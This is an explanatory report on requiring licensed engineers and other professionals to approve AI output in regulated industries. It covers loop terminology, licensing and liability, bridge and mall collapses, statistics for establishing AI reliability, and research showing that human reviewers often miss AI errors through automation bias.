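# Human approval of AI in regulated industries and the accountability of certified engineers

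## What a human in the loop is, and who counts as a certified engineer

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI output before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and engineering firms all use some version of this arrangement. In engineering, the approver is often a licensed or certified engineer, who signs the work and is as accountable for it as if no AI had been involved. The arrangement draws on two fields that developed separately. The study of automation concerns how much a machine may do by itself, while the regulation of professions concerns who may approve work that could hurt the public and what happens to that person when the work is wrong.

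### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's interactions with a system are used to train it further. These mixed origins may explain why the phrase is used loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists apply it both to a worker who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

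Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision, not by how near they are to the machine. A person in the loop is a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", because the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

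We can therefore tell these arrangements apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If the output doesn't take effect, the person is in the loop. If it takes effect but the person could have stopped it, the person is on the loop. If it takes effect and nobody could have stopped it, people are out of the loop. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives examples of the last two. When a bank's system blocks suspicious payments and an analyst can review and reverse the block, the analyst is on the loop. When a climate control system adjusts a building's temperature from its sensors with nobody involved, people are out of the loop.

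Requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto can look almost the same on a screen. They are adjacent levels on a scale of automation for air traffic control, which the aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the recommendation within a limited time. If a controller steps away and doesn't respond in time, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

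The human must also be able to intervene in practice. When Human Rights Watch defined these terms for weapons in 2012, it counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same reasoning applies when an operator has only half a second to veto an action or has two hundred screens to watch.

Labels such as "human in the loop" are a poor guide to the human's role. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a hospital model that makes a preliminary decision on whether a patient qualifies for emergency care, which a nurse must approve or override before anyone acts. The guide labels this "human-over-the-loop", but by the do-nothing test the nurse is in the loop. The nurse is also in the loop under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue in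 which a system with a human in the loop cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a study of US defence policy, finds that "in the loop" generally conveys only some degree of direct human involvement, an even looser meaning. Anyone reading a rule or a sales brochure will learn more from working out what happens when the reviewer is absent than from the label.

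Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene in the braking. Similarly, an engineer can be in the loop for a finished set of drawings but out of it for the hundreds of modelling choices the software used to produce them.

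### Approving, editing, monitoring and auditing

Approving means only accepting or refusing something that already exists. Editing goes further because it changes the content, so part of the result becomes the editor's own work. This can matter a good deal when someone later tries to trace an error to its source.

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, with the ability to step in at once. Auditing means going through its record afterwards, perhaps in daily logs or weekly reviews. Baum and Laux treat both as forms of being on the loop and separate them by timing, because a monitor can still change the decision in progress, while an auditor can only change how the system behaves from then on. For example, an audit of a design office might uncover a pattern of bad calculations, but a contractor may already have poured the concrete by then.

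Researchers disagree about whether approval amounts to oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats human in the loop as one common way of overseeing a system. Baum and Laux hold that oversight, in the sense of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is always done by someone on the loop, because an overseer has to stand outside the process, prepared and able to correct it. On their account, a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

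Baum and Laux allow that one person can be both a necessary step in a process and its overseer, but they warn that combining the roles brings conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, with too little checking. An engineer who approves drawings has both roles, because construction waits for the approval and the public relies on the same engineer to catch mistakes. Where nobody else can oversee the process, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level who looks at patterns across many decisions.

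### What makes an industry regulated

Most new AI rules call for a person with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who that person is. Some industries answered this question long before AI by restricting who could approve what.

In this report, an industry is regulated when people need permission before they act, must show evidence to get it, and can have it taken away. Engineering meets this definition under the *Model Law* (2023), a template that legislatures may adopt or alter. It comes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), through which the licensing boards of the US states and territories work together. Under the *Model Law*, practising engineering without a licence or an exemption is unlawful. Applicants must show education, experience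 and examination results, and the board can suspend or revoke a licence for reasons that include "any negligence, incompetence, or misconduct". A web designer, by contrast, can start work without showing any evidence of competence, and faces legal scrutiny only after something has gone wrong.

### Four things called certification

A certified engineer is one whom a regulator, professional body or authorised company has recognised as competent to approve certain work. "Certified" covers several kinds of recognition, which carry different powers.

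A statutory licence is permission to practise. US Professional Engineers hold one, as do professional engineers in Ontario, where the law restricts use of the word "engineer". An engineer with such a licence is one kind of certified engineer.

A professional title shows competence but does not necessarily give its holder an exclusive right to do the work. Britain relies mainly on titles. According to the Engineering Council's *FAQs*, anyone in the UK may call themselves an engineer, but only people who have been assessed by their peers and registered by the Council may use titles such as Chartered Engineer. The Council also says that the UK generally does not restrict who may practise as an engineer. The exceptions are mostly safety work, such as dams, aircraft maintenance and railway signalling. An engineer struck from a register of titles therefore loses a credential but can usually keep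 practising, unlike one who loses a statutory licence.

Delegated authority is the power to approve work on a regulator's behalf, given to a person or company outside the regulator. For example, an aviation authority can let a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of a design.

Approving a product is separate from licensing the person who uses it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes radiologists who read scans with the help of an AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. That clearance does not entitle anybody to read a scan, and a radiologist's licence is no evidence that the tool works. Similarly, a design office could buy approved software and still employ nobody with the authority to approve a drawing.

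### Doing the work and answering for it

Almost all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human in the loop is the default today, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence grows. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, an essay from Queen's University in Canada, objects to treating the human as a feature that designers add early and remove once the system improves. It argues that someone has to stand behind a decision that affects people's lives, however good the system becomes. This argument depends on what standing behind a decision involves, which can mean several things.

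Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences, and a person can have that duty without performing the task. In an example from the World Economic Forum's article, a lending model approves or declines applications, but regulators hold a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur responsible for its mistakes.

One possible consequence is professional discipline, in which a licensing board may reprimand or fine an engineer, or suspend or revoke the licence. Courts decide liability. Civil liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm, and criminal liability is exposure to punishment. Discipline and liability can arise separately. The *Model Law* makes negligence a ground for discipline without mentioning loss, so an engineer could lose a licence for negligent work on a bridge that is still standing. A firm can owe compensation for an employee's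 mistake on a drawing that none of its directors saw.

The person who inspects a building and the person who signs off on the report can be different, as a collapse in Canada shows. On June 23, 2012, part of the rooftop car park of the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, Ontario, fell in and killed two people. Robert Wood had inspected the building some weeks before. Canadian Consulting Engineer reported that his licence was suspended at the time. Engineers had no duty to tell clients about a suspension. According to The Canadian Press' *Engineer declared mall structurally sound before collapse* (2013), Wood's partner, Gregory Saunders, told a judicial inquiry that he had signed off on the report Wood prepared. The inquiry also heard that Saunders had long known of severe rust in the steel beams.

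The two men faced different consequences. Ontario's regulator brought disciplinary proceedings against Saunders and the firm (Engineering Dimensions, *Decision and Reasons*, 2016). British Columbia's regulator then opened its own case because of the discipline in Ontario (APEGBC, *Reasons for Decision*, 2016). Wood permanently lost his licence in November 2012, but over a matter unrelated to the mall (Professional Engineers Ontario, *Engineering licensing body clarifies use of the term "engineer"*, 2016).

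Wood, who did the inspection, was also the only person to face criminal charges. The man who signed the report faced discipline but was not charged. In June 2017 a judge acquitted Wood of criminal negligence. CTV News reported that the judge found the offence had not been proved beyond reasonable doubt, but said Wood must accept a "moral responsibility". SooToday's *'Plenty of blame to go around,' in Elliot Lake mall collapse* reports that the judge also sharply criticised the mall's owner and city officials.

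Responsibility was similarly divided after an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed in March 2018. Denney Pate had stamped the plans. ENR's *The Florida International University Tragedy* (2019) describes the many lawsuits that followed against the project team. Federal investigators found that the probable cause was calculation errors by the design firm, FIGG, and that an inadequate peer review by another company, Louis Berger, contributed. They also faulted the contractor, the university and the state transport department, among others, for not stopping work and closing the road below when the cracking became unacceptable. BTW Media notes that these safety findings do not determine criminal guilt, damages or professional discipline.

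The disciplinary case against Pate ended separately. In June 2022 the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2022) recorded that it had accepted his offer to give up his licence voluntarily and never reapply in the state. He lost the right to practise in Florida, but the case did not decide who owed money to whom.

Under the *Model Law*, a firm is responsible for the acts of its employees, and an engineer who works for a firm is still responsible for the engineering services he or she performs. An injured party may therefore have a claim against both the firm and the engineer, and the board may also hold a hearing over the same error.

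### The footbridge

Suppose an AI system produces the calculations and drawings for a footbridge but omits a load case, which is a combination of forces the structure has to withstand, such as a dense crowd on the deck in a high wind. A licensed engineer reviews the documents for two hours and seals them. The seal is the stamp or signature by which an engineer takes professional responsibility for a document, and under the *Model Law* it carries the engineer's name, licence number and jurisdiction. A contractor builds the bridge, and it fails, causing a $10 million loss.

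If nobody may build from unsealed drawings, the engineer was in the loop, because the bridge could not have been built without the engineer's seal. It is much less clear from two hours of review whether the engineer had responsible charge, which is the degree of direction and control that a licensed engineer must have over work before sealing it.

The engineer might have to answer to the licensing board, and a court might order the engineer to pay some or all of the damages. The same applies to the firm, particularly if it set the fee and timetable that left two hours for the job. The AI developer, the company that built or supplied the system, might be liable for a product that left out the load case, though its contract with the firm may affect that. The client and the contractor may also be responsible if anyone saw cracks and carried on. An insurer may pay a large part of the bill even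 though it did nothing wrong. The AI system has no licence or money, and no court can try it.

Several facts that could settle these questions are unknown. Someone may have been on the bridge when it failed. The engineer may have run an independent calculation or only read the one on the screen. The missing load case may have been obvious to any competent reviewer, or hidden in the settings of a model that the engineer never opened. The developer may have warned its customers that the system sometimes leaves out load cases.

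## Why regulators ask for human approval first

A regulator that won't let anyone build from AI-drafted drawings until an engineer has approved them can defend the rule with an argument that has five premises:

1. A new AI system lacks the record of past failures on which regulators normally base approval.
2. Existing statutes already give certain decisions to qualified people.
3. A qualified reviewer will catch errors that the AI makes.
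4. Use under review produces evidence that could later justify letting the AI act alone.
5. The public needs someone who can answer for a bad decision and face a sanction.

If all five premises hold, the regulator has good reason to begin with a human in the loop. Whether to keep the human there permanently is a separate question, because some, but not all, of the premises weaken as a system builds up a track record.

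### The missing failure record

Suppose a regulator would let an AI system produce designs without review if it made fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 designs. If each design has the same independent chance p of containing a dangerous error, the chance of n designs in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a given limit, we need enough designs in a row without a dangerous error that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing them. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

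For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000 designs, all free of dangerous errors. An office that finishes ten designs every working day would need about twelve years to finish that many. A single dangerous error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 designs.

This argument is older than modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written in the early 1990s by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, showed that testing could not establish the reliability that regulators expect of software such as flight controls. In the paper's example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

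In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If driverless cars killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, reliably detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

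Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected on a mailing list that a fleet of 100 cars is absurdly small. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the hard question comes before 100,000 cars are on the road, when a regulator has to decide whether to allow mass operation at all.

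Large fleets eventually produce a safety record. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver. The company estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and a car that never changes. Injuries are easier to compare than deaths because they are far more common.

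Design software can run through test cases faster than cars can. Butler and Finelli found that very high reliability is testable, in theory, when a system gets inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test. An AI design tool fits that description, since an office might need ten designs a day while the tool could generate thousands overnight. However, Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to determine whether each answer is right. If an engineer takes two hours to check a design, checking 30,000 designs takes 60,000 hours, or about thirty engineers working for a year.

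### Why 30,000 clean designs might not be enough

The rule of three assumes that every design is an independent trial with the same chance of error. Real design jobs differ in span, soil, loading and use, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about a footbridge in a high wind from 30,000 error-free designs for garden walls. Jobs are also not independent. If an office produces its designs in batches of 100 from a shared template, and an error in the template affects the whole batch, 30,000 designs amount to only about 300 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to 1 in 100.

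Salako and Muhammad (2026) make the same point in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* about software that monitors a driverless car. Successive decisions influence one another, so the assumption of identical, independent trials is "only approximate, at best". They also show that a record can mislead if it counts failures without separating them by type. A monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and a log that combines the two can make an unsafe system look acceptable, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A design office would have this problem if its log recorded only that an engineer had "corrected" a drawing, because the correction might have trimmed an oversized beam or added a load case that the AI had left out.

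A model update creates another difficulty, because the clean run belongs to the old version. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that an update may not be an improvement, even if developers expect it to help and the trend over many updates is good. The latest change could have sharply raised the failure rate, and a forecast based on the trend wouldn't reflect this until the next failure. A cautious regulator might therefore restart the count at zero after each update, and an AI developer that updates its model every few months would then never reach 30,000.

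Discarding all earlier evidence after a change probably loses too much. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the habit of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it, and propose a way to give it partial credit. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car itself stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work, so we still don't know how much old evidence should count for a new version of an AI model.

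Regulators can also use evidence that doesn't come from counting errors. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine a test run with no dangerous errors with an assessor's confidence before testing, using the least favourable beliefs consistent with that confidence. By their formula, an assessor who starts 80% confident that the AI makes no more than one dangerous error in 100,000 designs needs about 17,000 designs without one, rather than 30,000, to become 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

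Justifying the 80% is hard because machine learning rules out most of the established methods for showing that software is correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the footbridge, this might be an ordinary program that rejects any design without the load cases that the building code requires. It would have stopped that error without a human reviewer, but it would not catch hazards that nobody had written into its rules.

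The premise that AI systems lack a track record holds for most new systems now, but testing, conventional safeguards and years of use can all make it less true.

### What the law already requires

A rule that only a licensed engineer may seal drawings still applies when a firm starts using AI to draft them, so the regulator can keep a human in the loop without deciding anything about AI. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites two newer measures that also call for human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal would require human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. Oversight under the EU's Act needn't mean approving each output, and Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that the EU has put off meaningful enforcement until 2027 and 2028.

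The premise that the law requires human approval is the easiest to verify but the least informative about safety. A firm can use it to determine whose approval it needs today, but a legislature can't use it to decide whether to keep the requirement. Legislatures wrote licensing laws to keep unqualified people away from dangerous work and had no reason to compare an engineer with a machine. Htin objects that the newer laws require someone to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything.

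### What a reviewer adds

If an AI system makes a dangerous error in 1 design out of 1,000 and the reviewer misses 1 error in 10, only 1 dangerous design in 10,000 gets through. A second check is appealing because it would meet the regulator's limit immediately instead of after twelve years. But this result holds only if the reviewer misses no more than 1 in 10 of the AI's errors. A rate measured on a junior engineer's mistakes may not apply to the AI's.

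Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that shows how such calculations go wrong. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which suggests that some inputs are hard for everybody. The AI and the engineer could likewise both miss an unusual load case. A second AI system in the engineer's place could miss it too, particularly if it was trained on similar data.

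Reviewers can miss a lot even when they work conscientiously. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't find the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Requiring human approval can still be justified if reviewers remove more danger than they add when they "correct" a design that was right.

### Learning from reviewed work

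A human approval requirement would be easier to accept as a temporary measure if it produced the evidence needed to lift it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that an agent's autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

The record of reviewed work reflects the combined performance of the AI and the reviewer. If 30,000 approved designs produce no failures, the AI may have made no dangerous errors, or it may have made fifty, all of which the engineers caught. Only the first possibility would justify removing the engineers.

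Counting the reviewer's interventions doesn't solve this. Companies testing driverless cars have reported how often a safety driver took over, but Zhao and colleagues explain why this number is a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger and only luck prevents harm. As the car improves, drivers are also likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers could fall partly because supervision is getting worse. A company that wants a better number has an incentive to reduce takeovers rather than crashes. Similarly, an engineer in a design office might make fewer corrections because the drafts are better or because the engineer is more tired.

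Salako and Muhammad note that if a monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, we don't know that braking was necessary. To work out what would have happened without braking, analysts have to reconstruct the journey in a model, and their answer depends on the model.

Engineers are better placed than car makers on this point because they don't have to simulate what the AI would have done without human intervention. An office can save the AI's draft before anyone edits it, and an independent engineer can later check that draft in depth. If the office checked a random sample of 3,000 saved drafts and found no dangerous errors, it could claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors for that kind of work was below 1 in 1,000. An ordinary archive of approved drawings wouldn't support that claim. Reviewed use can therefore produce evidence for autonomy, but only if somebody pays for checks beyond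 the approval itself.

### Someone who can answer

Medsker and Virmani describe an "accountability vacuum" in which many people shape what an AI system does and none of them controls the result. They argue that calling the system autonomous makes this worse by drawing attention away from the people who set its permissions and chose to deploy it. An engineer's approval gives the public at least one person to question.

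Construction had a similar problem without AI. Dame Judith Hackitt led the review of building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. She found detailed rules with little or no enforcement, and people who saw their own tasks as separate from the purpose of providing safe buildings, according to IMechE's *There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes*, a report of her September 2026 lecture. Recent reforms in Britain put duties on manufacturers and construction firms, and those who fail to comply can face prison.

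One objection is that a name on a document can reassure the public without protecting it. Htin writes that the person nearest the machine can become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for faults in a system someone else designed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin treats the driver's inattention as a predictable result of asking a person to watch a machine that mostly works. If he's right, punishing the driver does little to make the next driver more alert.

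Regulators can test whether human approval catches errors. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes planting known errors in the work and measuring how many the reviewer finds. It also limits how often the reviewer may reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer who blocks everything is no use either. Very fast reviews combined with near-total approval count as a sign of rubber-stamping. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors to show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 1 in 20. Sixty is far more manageable than 30,000, so a regulator can assess the human review long before it can assess the AI.

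### The cost of waiting

Caution also causes harm when it delays an AI system that is already better than the people it would replace. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who estimated that introducing driverless cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

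Kalra also co-wrote the paper on test miles, and the two findings are in tension. Proving that a car is safer takes a long time, but waiting to deploy one that is already safer does harm. Strigini raises the related ethical problem that early deployment can put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

Evidence of how some AI systems perform is now available. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo itself reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Regulators would struggle to justify requiring a safety driver in every such car on the ground that its performance is unknown.

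In engineering the objection is weaker, because human approval doesn't keep the AI out of use. The office can benefit from its drafts from the first day, and the developer can learn from them. Society loses the reviewer's time and suffers any harm caused by the delay. That loss could still be serious. If a city has hundreds of ageing bridges and too few engineers to review AI-produced repair designs, some bridges will stay in poor condition for longer. However, anyone who claims that review does more harm than good would need to compare the AI's unreviewed designs with reviewed ones on the same kind of job, and include the harm from delay.

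### A sensible start or a permanent rule

A requirement for human approval can remain after the reasons for it have gone. A regulator who drops it will be blamed for the first failure afterwards, while hardly anyone notices the cost of unnecessary reviews. Engineers who earn fees from reviewing have little reason to complain. Kalra and Paddock propose regulation designed to change, with pilot studies that generate evidence and boards that review it on a schedule. A regulator could state at the outset what error rate would end the requirement for a given kind of work, and what evidence would be needed to show it. Some sector rules already allow human involvement to be reduced in stages.

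The footbridge example gives a rough idea of where such a threshold might lie. Suppose a two-hour review costs $400 and catches 60% of dangerous errors, each of which would cause a $10 million loss. If the AI makes one such error in 1,000 designs, each review prevents an average loss of $6,000. At one in 15,000, the review breaks even. At one in 100,000, it prevents an average loss of only $60. These figures are invented, and deaths, delays and mistaken corrections would all move the break-even point, but they show how the same rule can be sensible for a new system and wasteful for a mature one. The change would also need a lot of evidence, since demonstrating an error rate below one in 15,000 takes about 45,000 designs without a dangerous error.

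Anyone who thinks human approval should always be required needs a reason that still applies once an AI system has a good record. The most likely reason is accountability, because the public will want somebody to answer for a collapsed bridge however rarely bridges collapse. The Queen's University essay makes this kind of argument. But someone can be accountable for a decision without approving it in advance. A legislature could make an engineer or a company answer for an AI design system, as the bank manager in Kuala Lumpur answers for the lending model.

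## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Requiring an engineer's approval protects the public only if the engineer notices when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested many times whether people catch AI errors, though mostly with doctors, teachers and volunteers, not engineers. These reviewers caught some errors, but they also accepted wrong answers that many of them would have avoided working alone.

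### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by approving a beam size that the AI miscalculated. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine flagged nothing, as when an engineer overlooks the load case missing from the footbridge calculations.

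Errors of commission are easier to study, because an experimenter can give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and measured how often people switched from their own identification of an object to a wrong one from an AI. The rate was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could not correct anything until the advice appeared.

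Omissions matter at least as much in engineering. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI's electrical design for a home heat pump that looked plausible but left out key requirements of the US National Electrical Code. The designer found the gaps by questioning the AI at length. How people frame a task may also cause an AI model to leave something out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report, and predicts that a clinician with automation bias won't find the missing signal independently. Similarly, an AI told only to size a footbridge's beams might not mention the soft ground under the bridge's supports.

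### Experts who saw wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

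Later work tested whether training people about AI would protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

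Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, which makes the harm look larger than it would in a comparison with no advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included that baseline. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

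Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers defer more to an AI than to a human. They showed teachers the same student work with the same wrong grade, and varied only whether the label named a human or an AI as the grader. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness in an AI as competence. If engineers do the same, an AI that specifies heavier beams than necessary may get less scrutiny than one that specifies beams that are too light, even though the extra weight could overload the foundations.

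Among the more than 1,300 teachers in the Greek experiment, those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In breast imaging, by contrast, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training strongly protected radiology residents from automation bias, though only 20 residents took part. Perhaps knowing the task well protects a reviewer but being comfortable with the technology does not. A firm that assigns AI review to its most enthusiastic AI users may therefore be choosing the wrong reviewers.

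Some measured effects are much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 AI-assisted assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these switches and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). This rate looks low partly because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

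Experts working on problems in their own field may also be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result, for example to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

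*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study of knee scans in which AI assistance raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, yet automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain over the better of the two when that was the human and lose when it was the AI. This weakens the case for human review as a permanent safeguard, since AI systems keep improving.

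### Why reviewers miss errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something they almost never see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Experiments on automation bias rarely test the effect of such rare errors, because researchers need enough errors to measure how often people miss them. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the mammography experiment and in three of six in the Pakistan experiment. An engineer whose AI makes a serious error once in 500 designs could review its work for a year without seeing one.

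Reviewers also put in less effort when the AI seems confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment. Yet the same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

*Bias in the Loop* asked 2,784 people to check numbers that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a simple task close to the routine checking done in a design office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If approving a drawing takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the software encourages approval.

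The experts who estimated tumour cells overturned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but time pressure made their estimates less accurate.

Fluent output may make errors harder to see. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, 2025) compared AI-generated systems engineering documents with an expert's. When the AI was carefully prompted, text-analysis algorithms couldn't distinguish its documents from the expert's, but the AI's documents had serious failures that a reader might not detect. People have long taken clumsy writing and untidy drawings as signs of careless work, and AI removes those signs. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluency itself plausibly increases automation bias, but this hasn't been tested.

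Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own. An engineer who starts from the AI's list of load cases may check only those and miss one the AI left out.

### Skill that fades or never forms

A reviewer who stops doing the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. In examinations done without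 AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

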